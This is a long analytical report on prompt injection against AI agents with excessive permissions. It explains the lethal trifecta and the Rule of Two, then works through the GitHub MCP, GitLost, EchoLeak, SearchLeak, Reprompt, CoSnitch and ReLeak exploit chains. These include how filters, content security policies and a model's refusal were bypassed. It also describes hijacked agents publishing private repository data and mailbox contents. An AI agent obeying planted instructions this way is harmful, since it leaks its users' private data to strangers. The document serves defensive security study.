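# Prompt injection and excessive agent permissions: disclosed exploit chains and the controls tested against them

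## How text planted by an outsider becomes an agent's action

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. An attacker puts their own text where the model will read it, and the model treats it as an instruction. The usual result is a silly or misleading reply if the software can only produce text, but the instruction can lead to a payment or a leaked file once developers have connected the model to an inbox, a bank account or a company's source code. The problem was named in 2022 and has no complete fix, so the harm an attack can do depends heavily on what the software has permission to do.

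### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes AI agents as language models calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The loop starts when a user types a request. A surrounding program, the runtime, puts that request into one text along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, such as a function that searches a mailbox. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with stated arguments (for example, to search the mailbox for messages from a particular sender since Monday). The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

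When an agent searches a mailbox, the model writes a request and the runtime executes it with whatever login or key the user has supplied. A permission here means anything the agent can technically read, change or send this way, whether or not its task requires it. The runtime then adds the search result, which may be an email from a stranger, to the same text that contains the user's request.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker who never talks to the model can plant instructions in material it will later retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The planted text can sit on a web page or in a code repository until a model retrieves it, or the attacker can email it. Text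 on a web page can reach the model even if it is invisible to a human reader. Any text or image that an outsider could have created therefore counts as untrusted content, even if nobody has tampered with it.

An attacker may want the agent to call a tool that the user never asked for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can also make the call the user did ask for, but with an argument the attacker chose, so that a bill is paid to the wrong account. This is harder to notice because the list of tools used looks normal. The planted text doesn't have to look like a command, either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, meaning they read like the plausible requests con artists make.

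### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and computes a likely continuation of the whole sequence. Developers can add markers where the email starts and ends, and they can train the model to give less weight to the text between them. But the markers are also just tokens, and giving the email less weight is a learned tendency that some unforeseen wording may overcome.

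Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on database-backed websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless website would paste a visitor's input directly into a SQL command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could change the command. Parameterized queries fixed this. The program first sends the database a command with empty slots, and the database parses the command and settles its structure. The visitor's text goes into the slots only after parsing, so the database can store or compare the text but cannot execute it.

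Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, group SQL injection with buffer overflows and other old attacks in which data took the place of commands. They conclude that engineers defeated these attacks by changing the structure of the system, after attempts to recognize malicious input failed. They also explain that the same remedy is not available for prompt injection, because it relies on a grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser determine which part of a query is command and which is value. English has no such grammar, so "Please send me the figures" can be an instruction in one email and a quotation in another.

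Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that people with web security experience tend to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, but that prompt injection may never have one.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. This is a stronger signal than a marker in the text, but the model must still be trained to use it, and something outside the model has to decide which text is data.

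Models do not obey every planted instruction. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo* that their attacks worked against the best-performing agents of the time in fewer than a quarter of cases. Narisetty and colleagues observed a small model ignore an injection in a calendar entry and correctly report the day's three appointments. But models resist only some of the time, and an attacker can rephrase and try again. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95 percent of attacks, but Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this rate is a failing grade in web security.

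### The confused deputy

A model that follows the wrong person's instructions may act with authority that person lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an older case of this problem, involving a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in its own home directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

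Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two parties and no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority that they themselves lack. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. With capabilities, the user could not have redirected the output to the billing file, because doing so would have required giving the compiler a token for that file, which the user didn't have.

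An agent that reads a stranger's email with its user's login is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, and in one respect a worse one. The compiler took a file name from a single known place, while an agent uses the whole text to decide what to write, where to write it, and whether to write at all. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason and recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have its privileges reduced to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, which is almost nothing. The principle is hard to fault, but it rules out much of what people want an email agent for. Dual-LLM designs try to recover some of that usefulness by keeping the model that plans actions away from text written by outsiders.

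### Two kinds of excess

The general form of this advice is the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with only the privileges needed to complete the job. A companion principle, that the system must check every access to every object, is the basis for the reference monitors that some researchers now place between an agent and its tools.

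An agent's permissions are excessive if they go beyond what its user is allowed to do or beyond what its current task needs. In an example from Saltzer and Schroeder, an airline lets its reservation clerks make and cancel bookings but not print passenger lists. If a clerk's AI agent can print a passenger list, it has access the clerk lacks, which is an access-control failure that ordinary security checks can catch. If the clerk asks the agent to look up a departure time and the agent can also cancel bookings, it has more access than the task needs. Checking the clerk's identity won't reveal this problem, because the clerk is allowed to cancel bookings.

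Most of the publicly disclosed attack chains use a login that the user was entitled to have but that gives the agent more access than the task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing which specific actions anyone has authorized. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of software weaknesses, divides the problem into three causes. An agent may have tools it does not need, tools with wider rights than they need, or too much freedom to act without a person's approval.

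Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because nobody may know the agent's task in advance. Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they leave open. Some specify both the action and its details. Others specify an action but leave the details to a document ("pay this bill"). In the loosest, the user asks the agent to do whatever the document requires. Attacks succeeded much more often on the loosest requests. In those cases, the agent's next action legitimately depends on untrusted text, so there is no fixed task to measure its permissions against.

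### An example in four stages

Suppose a gardening club runs a pumpkin competition, and the secretary has an agent that summarizes the entries. The agent uses the secretary's account, which also has access to a shared folder with the judges' draft scores. One entrant's email includes a request to send them the scores, written in white text on a white background.

The entry point is the email, which anyone could have written. The authority is the secretary's login, particularly its access to the judges' folder, which the agent does not need to summarize the morning's mail.

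The effect depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose it can only read, and its summary goes only to the secretary. If the model follows the hidden request, it opens the score sheet and perhaps copies some numbers into the summary. The entrant learns nothing, because only the secretary, who is allowed to see the scores anyway, receives them. But a read-only agent can still mislead its user. The entrant could have planted a false statement that a rival had withdrawn, and the secretary might have believed it.

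If the agent can also send email, the same message from the entrant and the same mistake by the model lead the agent to email out the scores. This is called exfiltration, moving private data to a place the attacker can read. Nobody has stolen a password, and the mail server has handled an ordinary message from an ordinary account.

The attack can be stopped at any of the earlier points. The club could filter incoming mail for hidden text, though the filter would miss some phrasings. It could deny the agent access to the judges' folder without inconveniencing the secretary, since the summaries never needed it. Restricting the agent to known recipients, or having the secretary approve each message, would stop the scores from leaving, but the model would be as likely as before to follow planted instructions. Willison lists well over a dozen products with data-theft flaws and notes that the vendors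 usually fixed them in this last way, by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

An agent with "read-only" access may still be able to send data out. If its summary can display an image from an outside server, fetching the image sends that server a request, which can carry data. The disclosed incidents can be described by the same four elements (entry, authority, effect and repair), and the most informative detail is often an overlooked way of sending data.

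### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The two pumpkin agents differed in their ability to send information. Willison generalized the point in June 2025 as the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Anyone who gets text in front of an agent with all three can make it steal data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Users can easily combine the three without intending to, because they increasingly connect agents to tools from different suppliers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

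The trifecta covers only data theft. Saltzer and Schroeder listed three kinds of violation: unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and denial of its use. Only the first requires data to leave the system. If the gardening club's agent could edit the score sheet but not send anything, the entrant could still win the competition by getting it to change the scores. In AgentDojo's simulated travel agency, one attacker's goal is to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris.

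Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to cover this. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, [C] it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule is modeled on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, under which browser code should combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

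Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot with access to a user's inbox. Its developers can admit only mail from trusted senders (which removes A), run the bot in a test environment without real data (which removes B), or hold outgoing mail for approval unless the recipient is trusted (which removes C). An agent can also change configuration partway through a task, browsing the web first and then opening internal systems, if it loses the ability to communicate when it switches. The switch has to be one-way because whatever the agent read on the web is still in its context.

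Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". One of those combinations, untrustworthy input and the power to change state, can cause harm even when no private data is involved. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] was meant to include every sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that do not matter, such as those inside a sealed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

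The reply's defense of the rule depends mostly on what counts as "sensitive". Someone has to recognize beforehand that a pumpkin score sheet is worth protecting, even if the club would happily publish it. The rule also doesn't cover text that misleads the user, as Meta acknowledges, or users who approve whatever appears on the screen. It doesn't limit how much access an agent has within the two properties it keeps, either. An agent may satisfy the rule and still be able to read ten thousand files when its task concerns one, which is why Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

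### How researchers score defenses

AgentDojo is the usual benchmark for these defenses. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 legitimate tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls, and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases (40 × 6 in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in the bank). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

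The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks it completes, measured both with and without an attack under way. Judging a defense requires both numbers, because an agent that refuses all work has an attack success rate of zero. A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's lack of ability. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Static tests use attacks fixed in advance, while in adaptive tests the attacker revises them in response to how the defended system behaves. AgentDojo was designed so that others could add adaptive attacks, but most evaluations of published defenses use the fixed set. Ma and colleagues found that a filter called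 PIGuard stopped every static attack on one agent, but that adaptive attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time.

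## GitHub agents with one credential for public and private code

GitHub stores a software project's files and their change history in a repository. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner has admitted can read a private one. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, which is a written bug report or request, in a public repository. Many developers have both kinds of repository under one account, and a single access token, the key that lets software act for the account, can cover all of them. An agent with such a token can use it to read both strangers' issues and confidential code.

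### A leak through a Pac-Man project

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated the consequences with GitHub's official MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions to an agent as tools. The security company's researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private ones containing personal projects. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, running Claude 4 Opus. They then opened an issue in the public repository and planted instructions in it, as any stranger could have done.

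The attack took effect only when the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, went through the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) in the public repository. The proposed text included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plans to move to South America. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the text did not go directly into the project's README file, its introductory page. But anyone can see a pull request in a public repository, so the information was public whether or not the owner accepted the change.

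The owner had a chance to stop this, because Claude Desktop by default requires the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop monitoring what the agent does. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as the researchers' suspicion, and neither account gives a figure. DevClass adds that confirmation prompts only protect people who check the details of every action, which becomes burdensome with heavy use. In the Pac-Man case, a user would have had to notice that a request to read a file, which is normal when fixing a bug, named the wrong repository.

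### Why Invariant called the problem architectural

The MCP server worked as designed. It received requests with a valid token and returned data that the token's owner was entitled to see. Nobody had tampered with the tools, unlike in earlier "tool poisoning" attacks, where the attacker controls a tool. Invariant therefore called the problem architectural, meaning that it came from how the parts were combined and that GitHub could not fix it by patching the server. Changing the model would not fix it either, since any agent that used the server was exposed.

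GitHub's server receives the same file request whether the owner or a stranger's issue prompted it, so it can't tell the two cases apart. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem because it received a file name with no indication of whose authority to use. Willison observed that GitHub's server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself.

A list of approved tools would not have stopped this attack. In the sequence described in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), the agent listed the issues, listed the repositories it could access, read a file in each, and wrote to a file in the public one. An agent that fixes bugs needs almost all of these tools to read the report, read the code and propose a change, so an administrator approving tools by name would have had good reason to approve them. The attack differed from normal use in the calls' arguments, specifically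 which repository each call named, and the same file-reading tool serves public and private repositories.

Ntousakis considers two ways to make the difference between public and private files visible. The tool could return a label with the repository's confidentiality level, or developers could replace it with two tools, one for public files and one for private files. Splitting the tool would make its name more informative, but the model would have to pick the right one. A fixed list of allowed tools still wouldn't be enough, because reading a private file is harmless in some sessions and dangerous in others. Ntousakis's own design, SAMOS, puts a gateway between the agent and the server and keeps a confidentiality label for the whole session. After the agent has read a public issue, the gateway refuses requests for private files. Someone has to label the tools by hand, and the labels have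 only two levels, high and low.

Invariant was right that there was no bug to patch, but it understated what GitHub could do. GitHub records which repositories are private and who wrote each issue, so it can use either to restrict what an agent sees. It has since added several restrictions. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan can stop an agent from publishing a password, but not a salary or a list of project names, which don't look like credentials.

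Another restriction would have hidden the planted issue by showing agents only issues and comments from people with push access, meaning the right to change a repository's code. DevClass reported this proposal and called it "interesting but crude" because it would also hide useful contributions. GitHub offers this filter as "lockdown mode". Its documentation says maintainers may need to switch the filter off for jobs such as sorting new issues and detecting spam, which require the agent to read posts from the public.

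### GitLost: the same pattern in GitHub's own product

In the Pac-Man case, a user had connected a separate chat application to GitHub. With Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026, GitHub also provides the environment the agent runs in. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, starts an agent whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. There may be no user present to confirm the agent's actions.

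GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, warned that an agent hijacked by prompt injection could place secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. When the product entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) described several safeguards. The agent has read-only permissions by default and runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. To post something, it submits a proposal, which a separate job checks and publishes.

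On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack that got past these safeguards. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organization, public and private. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting. The agent fetched the README from a public repository and from a private one, then posted both in a public comment.

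Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories and that the leaked private README held only a heading and a three-word description. But the agent could have read and published other files in the same way.

The model had refused the planted request when it appeared on its own. Levi varied the wording until a slight change made the request look like a continuation of the existing task, and the model complied. MCP Directory's *GitLost* interprets this as a failure of a separate threat-detection job, which scans proposed output before publication. Levi's description fits a refusal by the model itself, so it is unclear how many layers of defense the new wording bypassed.

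Other safeguards worked but did not prevent this attack. The agent had read-only access to the private repository, but the attack only needed to read it. A firewall that restricts traffic to outside sites does not block comments on GitHub. MCP Directory found two policies in the published configuration, one governing which repositories the agent could read and another governing which actions it could take. Neither checked whether the text of an approved comment came from a private repository. A list of approved tools would again have failed, because the workflow's purpose was to reply to the issue.

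Levi's claim that an attacker needed only to open an issue in a public repository and wait is true of some organizations but probably not all. The tested workflow ran when someone assigned the issue, and MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. A stranger would need an organization that assigns issues automatically or a workflow with a different trigger, and Levi reports that other triggers worked too. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that the stranger would also have to get past. It ranks content by how far the project trusts its author, and in public repositories its default setting admits only content from owners, members and collaborators. The most exposed organizations are therefore probably those that turned the filter off so that an agent could handle reports from the public.

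### Who gave the agent its access

According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent in Agentic Workflows can by default read only its own repository and public ones, and a developer must add another credential before it can read other private repositories. The permissions in Noma's workflow file covered only the repository it ran in. According to MCP Directory, the wider access came from a token that the researchers had configured separately.

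Several developers objected on these grounds in comments under Noma's test issue. They argued that Noma had created a token covering private repositories, given it to an agent that answered the public, and blamed GitHub. One pointed out that GitHub's documentation already told users to grant access to as few repositories as possible. MCP Directory accepts these facts but replies that a demonstration has to create the condition it demonstrates. The important question is how many real organizations have made the same choice. MCP Directory thinks some have, because one token for everything is convenient, but it has no count.

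The objection is correct about who granted the access, but GitHub's design made the mistake easy to make and hard to see. The "allowed-repos" setting controls which repositories the agent's tools can reach, and GitHub documents its default as "all", meaning every repository the token covers. A developer who adds a broad token to read one extra repository also gives the agent access to the rest, unless they change this setting. Developers can also store a token under a name GitHub reserves, and it takes effect without appearing in the workflow file. A reviewer could see a short list of read-only permissions in that file and not realize that the agent had more.

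GitHub blocks strangers from reading private repositories, but once an agent can read private code and also answer strangers, whether the code stays private depends partly on the model's judgment. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a consultant, Vijendra Malhotra, who goes too far in saying that a private repository was only ever an organizational boundary, which held while every reader was a human employee.

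### GitHub's response

Noma informed GitHub before publishing and suggested a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported in *'GitLost'* that GitHub had not added the note and had not responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site. GitLost received no CVE number, the usual identifier for a publicly catalogued software vulnerability.

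A week later, on 13 July, GitHub issued version 0.82.9 of its Agentic Workflows software as a preliminary release. It corrected the default policy on one of the routes by which an agent reads GitHub, so that a workflow running in a public repository could not read private ones through that route. It also added a setting that lets developers allow data to move from private repositories to public ones. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the pull request that introduced the setting, describes it as an exemption from protections already in the gateway's specification. When a workflow is compiled in strict mode, the software rejects a blanket exemption and accepts only exemptions for named servers.

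GitHub did not link these changes to GitLost, and the existing specification suggests that at least some of the work was already planned. The changes address the weakness more directly than a documentation note would, because a developer who wants an agent to make private data public now has to allow this in the configuration.

An earlier change had reduced the number of broad tokens in use. On 11 June, GitHub announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) that workflows could use the token built into GitHub Actions, so many developers no longer had to create and store a long-lived personal token. This doesn't help with work across private repositories, because GitHub still tells users that an agent needs a personal token to read other repositories.

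Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no reported exploitation of GitLost as of 7 September, and Invariant's demonstration used an account set up for the purpose. However, Microsoft (2026) observed similar prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. Those attempts show that outsiders are looking for such agents, but they don't establish that anyone has obtained private code.

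### A third case in Azure DevOps

Later in July, a similar problem came to light in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported that hidden instructions there could manipulate a coding agent into accessing sensitive data with a developer's permissions. Invariant's demonstration also relied on an individual developer's permissions, whereas in GitLost the permissions came from a token attached to an automated workflow. Either way, the attacker can benefit from access that the hosting service would not have given them directly.

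### Would access to one repository have been enough?

If the agent in the Pac-Man case had held a token for that repository alone, it might still have followed the planted instructions and opened a strange pull request, but GitHub would have refused its requests for private files. The same restriction would have stopped GitLost. If Noma had not added the broader token, or had set "allowed-repos" to the current repository, the agent could have posted the public README but not the private one. In the Azure DevOps case, a narrower credential would have protected sensitive data in other projects but not in the project the agent was working on.

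GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* recommends preventing reads that a task does not need. Its example rule allows the agent to read every repository the organization owns. This rule blocks access to other people's repositories but would not have stopped GitLost, because the public and private repositories had the same owner.

Even a credential limited to one repository can be powerful if it allows changes. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* warns that an agent able to push code may be able to alter the repository's automated jobs. Those jobs can have access to the repository's secrets and an unrestricted network connection, so the agent could gain more access than its own token provides. Neither Invariant's chain nor GitLost required altering these jobs.

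Invariant proposed limiting the session instead of the token. Its sample rule raises a violation if an agent's tool calls in one session name more than one repository. A developer could then use one token for both private code and public issues, provided that each is handled in a separate session that starts without the other's contents. The rule would have stopped the Pac-Man agent at its first attempt to read a private file. It would also have stopped GitLost, because each run of an Agentic Workflow is in effect a session. The rule would have to cover the tool that lists an account's repositories, because Invariant's agent disclosed the names of private projects as well. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, and DevClass cautions that tools of this kind are not a complete fix.

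Either restriction would have interfered little with the legitimate work in these two demonstrations. The agent could fix a Pac-Man game without knowing its owner's salary, and an automatic reply to a public issue seldom needs to quote private files. Other projects would be affected more. GitHub's documentation describes an agent that reviews a proposed change by checking it against a shared library and the organization's configuration standards, which are kept in separate repositories. Another agent opens issues in a central tracking repository when people report problems in individual components. A strict limit of one repository would rule out both, and developers would have to do the comparison themselves or write conventional software for it.

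A rule that only blocks private data from reaching public places would preserve more of this work. An agent could compare two private repositories and report the result in a third, as long as the same people were allowed to read all three. GitHub's July changes and Ntousakis's session labels both come closer to such a rule, although under Ntousakis's scheme an agent that has read a public issue cannot open private files, even if its answer would go somewhere private. Ntousakis suggests using separate agents and sessions for public and private material.

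Some useful tasks would still require an exception. For example, if a customer reports a bug in a public repository and the cause is in a private library, an agent cannot explain the cause publicly without revealing something about the private code. GitHub lets organizations pause a workflow until a designated reviewer approves its output, so a maintainer could read the explanation before it became public.

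## Microsoft 365 Copilot and access to a whole mailbox

In the GitHub cases, someone had given an agent a token that covered more repositories than its job required. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, has broad access from the day an employee starts using it. Companies buy it largely so that employees can ask questions about their own mail and files.

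### What Copilot can read

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material and passes it to the language model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) says Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites. It can also look up the employee's calendar. Copilot reaches all of these through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to read a company's Microsoft 365 data, with the same read permissions as the employee.

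Copilot has no more access to a mailbox than the employee using it, but that can be far more than a task requires. An employee who asks when Thursday's meeting starts needs one calendar entry, yet Copilot can search years of correspondence to answer. Restricting its access in advance is difficult because nobody knows which message holds the answer until Copilot has searched for it.

On GitHub, private code and public issues at least sit in separate repositories, but an inbox may hold a stranger's message next to a confidential one from the finance director. Copilot therefore combines private data with untrusted content by default. However, it seemed to have no way to send anything out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that Copilot could not send email on its own and that only signed-in employees could use it.

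### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to extract data through Copilot and reported it to Microsoft. They published the attack as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) uses "zero-click" to mean that attackers needed no interaction from the user.

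The attack began with an email, which could come from any outside address and which the employee did not have to open. But the employee did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve that email. Aim Labs made this more likely by making the email look relevant to many routine office topics, and in its demonstration Copilot retrieved the email when asked about several of them.

Microsoft had several defenses in place, and the attack got past each of them:

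- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers worded their email as a request to its human reader and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through. Ravia notes that good training data for such classifiers is scarce.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, since a link's address can carry data to whoever runs the server. The filter recognized the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one. The same gap applied to images, which a browser fetches without waiting for a click.
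- A content security policy, which is a list of the servers a page may load things from, stopped the browser from fetching images from unknown servers. Microsoft Teams was on the list, and one of its services would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data to the researchers' server in the course of fetching the image.

An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint and would have required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The researchers then found another permitted Microsoft service that needed no such step. They also got Copilot to omit the email from the sources it normally cites, so an employee would have had little reason to suspect an outside message.

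The data at risk was whatever the model had in its context at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched through Graph, and preloaded details such as the user's and organization's names. That is less than the whole mailbox, but it is likely to include the documents the employee was asking about.

Microsoft began repairs in April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, whereas in GitLost a token with narrower permissions would have protected the private file.

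### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis published another attack on Copilot, this time on the part that searches company data. *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes a one-click attack that combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws.

SearchLeak began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which reputation filters have no reason to block. Many search pages accept a query inside a link and run it when someone clicks. Copilot treated the text in the link as instructions, so an employee who clicked was in effect submitting a stranger's request as their own. EchoLeak had planted its text in an email that Copilot retrieved, but SearchLeak put it where the user's own request belongs, so a defense that distrusted only retrieved material would have missed it.

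The web flaws let the data leave. Copilot neutralized active markup only after an answer was complete, while the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and could request an image before the protection took effect. The content security policy should then have limited that request to approved servers, but Bing was approved, and its image search would fetch an address supplied in the request. This kind of flaw, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request for them, is called server-side request forgery. According to Varonis, the chain fails if any of its three parts is missing.

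In the demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email. This alone can be serious, because services often put one-time login codes there. Varonis argues that the same method would have worked for meeting details, SharePoint documents and OneDrive files, since Copilot searches with all of the user's Graph permissions. The planted request could specify what to search for, so the attacker did not have to wait for the employee to raise an interesting topic.

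Microsoft published its record of the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June 2026. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it "Critical" on the company's own severity scale but gives it 6.5 out of 10, a medium score, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, a high score. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that both scores were 6.5, but the change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows a separate analysis added on 8 June, and vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) attributes the 7.5 to the database.

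The two scores differ only because Microsoft assumed the victim had to act and the database assumed no action was needed. Varonis's account supports Microsoft, because the attack required a click. Both scores rate the loss of confidentiality as high, so the difference doesn't reflect how much mail an attacker could reach. EchoLeak also received two different scores, 9.3 and 7.5, both listed in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

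### The consumer product, and a return to email

Varonis also found two attacks on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Like SearchLeak, both began with a click on a link. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes one that could extract a user's location and past conversations. Copilot's safeguard against putting private data into a web request covered only the initial request. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. On 14 January, Underhill's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (2026) described it as newly disclosed. The flaw did not affect customers of the business product.

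Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, which users can connect to outside services such as Gmail and Google Drive. The attack made Copilot read data from those services and send it out through its normal ability to fetch a web page. *CoSnitch* dates Varonis' report to Microsoft to December 2025 and the patches to 18 August 2026. Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

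In December 2026 the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, presented three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that begin with an email (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). As in EchoLeak, the victim did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) notes that a legitimate request to Copilot was enough to trigger the leak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three different routes for the stolen data: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no exploitation.

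| Attack | Product | Repaired | Published | What the user had to do | How data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Ask Copilot a question | Image fetched through Teams |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | January 2026 | January 2026 | Click a link | Copilot's web requests |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Click a link | Image fetched through Bing |
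| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | Click a link | Copilot's web requests |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | September to November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Ask Copilot a question | Image address, saved-file link or code |

### Too much access, or a way out?

One explanation for these attacks is that Copilot can read too much. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* argues for least privilege on every account, whether a person or an assistant uses it, so that an intruder finds less. Varonis sells software that reduces permissions, but the argument fits SearchLeak well. The planted request could direct Copilot's search, so the employee's access limited what an attacker could take. If a company had shared its salary files too widely, any employee's click might have exposed them.

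Correcting employees' permissions would protect only files they should not have had access to, not their own mailboxes, where the login codes arrive. To protect the mailboxes, Microsoft would have to give Copilot narrower rights than its user has and adjust them for each question.

The explanation fits EchoLeak less well, because that attack took data already in the model's context. Suppose an employee asks about a planned acquisition and Copilot retrieves only the three documents it needs to answer. If the same search also retrieves the attacker's email, those documents can leak, even when Copilot can read nothing else. Least privilege, as usually understood, would have reduced the damage but not prevented it.

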